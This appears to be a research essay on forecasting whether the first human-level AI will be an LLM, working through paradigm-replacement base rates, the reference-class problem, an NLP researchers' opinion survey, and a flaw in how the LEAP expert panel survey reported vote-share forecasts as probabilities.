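The most obvious base-rate argument about form is that AI research has changed methods before. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), written for a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, a group of American computer scientists, lists three earlier paradigms: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning. People hailed each as the start of a new age of AI, and each produced important applications, but newer paradigms eventually replaced all three. Daniel Filan makes the same kind of argument when he compares LLMs with AlphaGo.

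Jensen and colleagues also explain why a dominant paradigm usually looks like the final one. Its early supporters draw attention to what it can do, and its limitations become visible only later. Researchers are busy using the new methods, and a successor is often obvious only in retrospect. The task force describes six possible successors: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic (using hardware that imitates neurons), embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. It doesn't claim that any of them is likely.

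To turn this history into a probability, one has to assume something about how long paradigms last. Suppose they last L years on average, and that the chance of being replaced is the same every year. The probability that the present paradigm survives another t years is then:

S(t) = e^(−t/L)

If L is 15, the present paradigm has a 72% chance of surviving five more years and a 19% chance of surviving 25. These figures are only illustrative, because Jensen and colleagues don't say how long each earlier paradigm lasted.

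Their dates allow a rough estimate of how long a paradigm lasts. They date modern AI from 1956 and the latest change of paradigm from about 2010, so three paradigms lasted 54 years, or 18 years each. Symbolic processing and knowledge-based systems both work by explicit rules, and counting them as one paradigm raises the average to 27 years. Counting them separately and treating the transformer of 2017 as the start of a new paradigm gives four in 61 years, or about 15 years each. Filan's example involves an even narrower category, since AlphaGo and LLMs are both deep learning. AlphaGo's famous victory came only seven years before GPT-4.

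The answer also depends on when HLAI arrives. The table uses 2031 and 2051, which are 5 and 25 years after 2026, and 2042, the year by which respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

| What counts as a paradigm | Average life | Survives to 2031 | Survives to 2042 | Survives to 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most fashionable type of system | 7 years | 49% | 10% | 3% |
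| As listed, plus a new one from 2017 | 15 years | 72% | 34% | 19% |
| As listed by Jensen and colleagues | 18 years | 76% | 41% | 25% |
| All rule-based AI counted as one | 27 years | 83% | 55% | 40% |

The same history therefore supports estimates from 3% to 83%, depending on when a respondent expects HLAI and whether they think of deep learning as one long paradigm or think in terms of shorter-lived fashions. Expecting HLAI soon and seeing deep learning as one paradigm both strengthen the argument that the first HLAI will be an LLM.

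Uncertainty about when HLAI will arrive slightly raises the chance that the present paradigm survives until then. If HLAI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in 25, and L is 15, that chance is the average of 72% and 19%, or about 45%. If HLAI were certain to arrive in 15 years, the average of the two dates, the chance would be 37%.

The assumption of a constant chance of replacement is also questionable, because it ignores a paradigm's age. The present paradigm may be near its end if paradigms tend to run out of ideas at a similar age, or it may last much longer than its predecessors if the huge investment in it makes it harder to replace. Three or four cases are too few to tell which is more likely.

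The fact that all the earlier paradigms were replaced is also less informative than it sounds, because one that hadn't been replaced would be the present paradigm and wouldn't be on the list. Even if some paradigm eventually leads all the way to HLAI, every paradigm before it will have been replaced. The relevant evidence is how long the earlier ones lasted.

Replacing a paradigm doesn't mean discarding it, either. Jensen and colleagues say that the new paradigms built on the insights of the old ones, so the next one might well keep a transformer as a component. If S is the chance that the present paradigm survives until HLAI, and q is the chance that people would still call the first HLAI an LLM with tweaks if it doesn't, then:

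P(LLM with tweaks) = S + (1 − S) × q

This assumes that a surviving paradigm would produce an LLM. With S at 34% and q at 30%, the probability of an LLM is 54%. A person could fully accept the base-rate argument and still think an LLM with tweaks is the most likely outcome.

People who expect an LLM can object that earlier paradigms are poor comparisons. By Kokotajlo's standards, three or four loosely similar cases are an analogy rather than a reference class, which needs a larger sample and a closer match. Kahneman and Tversky discuss a similar difficulty in choosing a reference class to forecast a book's sales. A broad class, such as all hardback novels, has plenty of data but includes books very unlike the new one, while a narrow class, such as books by the same author, matches better but may be too small.

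After hearing the base rate, Kahneman asked Fox whether anything made their team better than the others. Fox said no. LLM enthusiasts would say yes, since no earlier method handled nearly as many different tasks. This difference is real and justifies giving the present paradigm better odds than its predecessors. Still, Kahneman and Tversky warn that detailed knowledge of a case makes it seem unique and makes it harder to see how other cases are relevant, and the researchers who answer these surveys know LLMs in more detail than almost anyone. The history of AI is a good reason not to be 95% sure that the first human-level AI will be an LLM, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 40% and 70%.

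Reminding respondents of this history might change their answers, but no published survey appears to have tested this by randomly assigning inside-view and outside-view versions of a question about form. Studies of question wording have found large effects on predicted dates, but the size and direction of any effect on form are unknown.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest that asking what a new product will cost leads people to add up its components, while asking by what percentage it will exceed its budget is likely to remind them of other projects that overspent. Similarly, a survey could ask one group to describe the first HLAI, as McLean's interviewees did, and ask the other to first list the main approaches to AI since 1956 and say how long each was dominant. If 50% of one group and 35% of the other expected an LLM, the survey would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance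 of detecting the difference. That's ten times McLean's sample, but AI Impacts could easily survey that many people.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

People who defer to their field have to know what it believes, and they may be badly wrong about that. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, then predicted what share of active NLP researchers would agree.

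One statement in the survey was that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents predicted on average that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

| Statement | Share who agreed | How respondents' predictions compared |
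|---|---|---|
| Scaling will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 30 points too high |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some problems | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Strong assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some problems | 51% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Some text-only model could understand language | 51% | 2 points too low |

The respondents overestimated support for scaling and underestimated support for its main alternatives. They estimated opinion much more accurately on whether language models could understand language, perhaps because researchers had argued about it so openly that everyone knew the field was split. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of scaling may not have reflected what most of the community thought. People who said they were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average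 error, 20.9 points, though the least and most accurate groups were only about two points apart.

The survey was run in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, so the 17% is no guide to opinion in 2026. The statement also concerns NLP problems, which are narrower than HLAI. The sample was flawed too. Michael and colleagues analysed responses from 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey. These 327 had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they were about 5% of all the researchers who met that criterion. Americans were overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

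Respondents were predicting the views of all active researchers, so their estimate of 47% could be correct if enthusiasts for scaling mostly didn't reply. About 49% of nonrespondents would have to agree, nearly three times the share among respondents. This is possible, but false beliefs about the community seem a simpler explanation for most of the gap.

Anyone who deferred to the field about scaling in 2022 would probably have adopted an opinion that the field didn't hold. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers made a similar mistake about dates when they predicted that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. In both cases, respondents overestimated support for the more dramatic view. This strengthens the case for asking people not to defer, at least when no recent survey shows them what others believe.

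### Forecasting the panel instead of the world

LEAP deliberately asked its panellists to predict one another's opinions. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in more than three pages. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panellists then forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes this wording and points out that the institute's report presented the answers as probabilities.

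The LEAP report originally mistook a forecast share of votes for a probability when it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario by 2030. The two can differ widely. If you expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote, you may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, gives a full account of the mistake.

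Let p be a panellist's probability that progress will be rapid. If it is, the panellist expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it isn't, a share b. The expected share is then:

p × a + (1 − p) × b

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. Three panellists with very different beliefs could therefore all answer 23%.

| Panellist's belief | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Answer |
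|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel will be unanimous and right | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Progress won't be rapid, but some will say it was | 0% | Irrelevant | 23% | 23% |
| Progress may be rapid, but many won't admit it | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the first panellist's answer equals their probability of rapid progress. If LEAP scored by absolute error, that panellist's best answer would instead be 0%, because they think it more likely than not that nobody will choose "rapid".

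The probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid" differs from the probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

It's unclear which question the panellists answered. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and titotal thinks many others probably did too, given the long descriptions and the lack of a reminder at the end. Some of the 23% may therefore come from people who gave their own probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected the report to match the question as written, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

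The institute had sensible reasons for asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a vote gives an answer to score the forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the LEAP researchers, also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will say progress was rapid whatever happens, but whose forecast of what his peers will say could still be useful. titotal accepted that this was reasonable but replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Karger also objected that the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

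A metaprediction (a forecast of what others will say) would have one advantage for questions about form, because a panel's vote would settle whether the first HLAI counts as an LLM with tweaks. But forecasters would have to predict how the panel will use words as well as what engineers will build. Someone certain that the first HLAI will be a transformer with an internal loop might still expect the panel to split evenly over what to call it.

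titotal's proposed remedy for LEAP would work here too. The survey would first ask for the respondent's own probability that the first HLAI will be an LLM with tweaks. It would then ask how likely the panel is to choose that label, and what share would choose it if the respondent turned out to be right. The panel's vote could settle the questions about the panel, while the respondent's own probability would stay separate from any guess about what other people will say.
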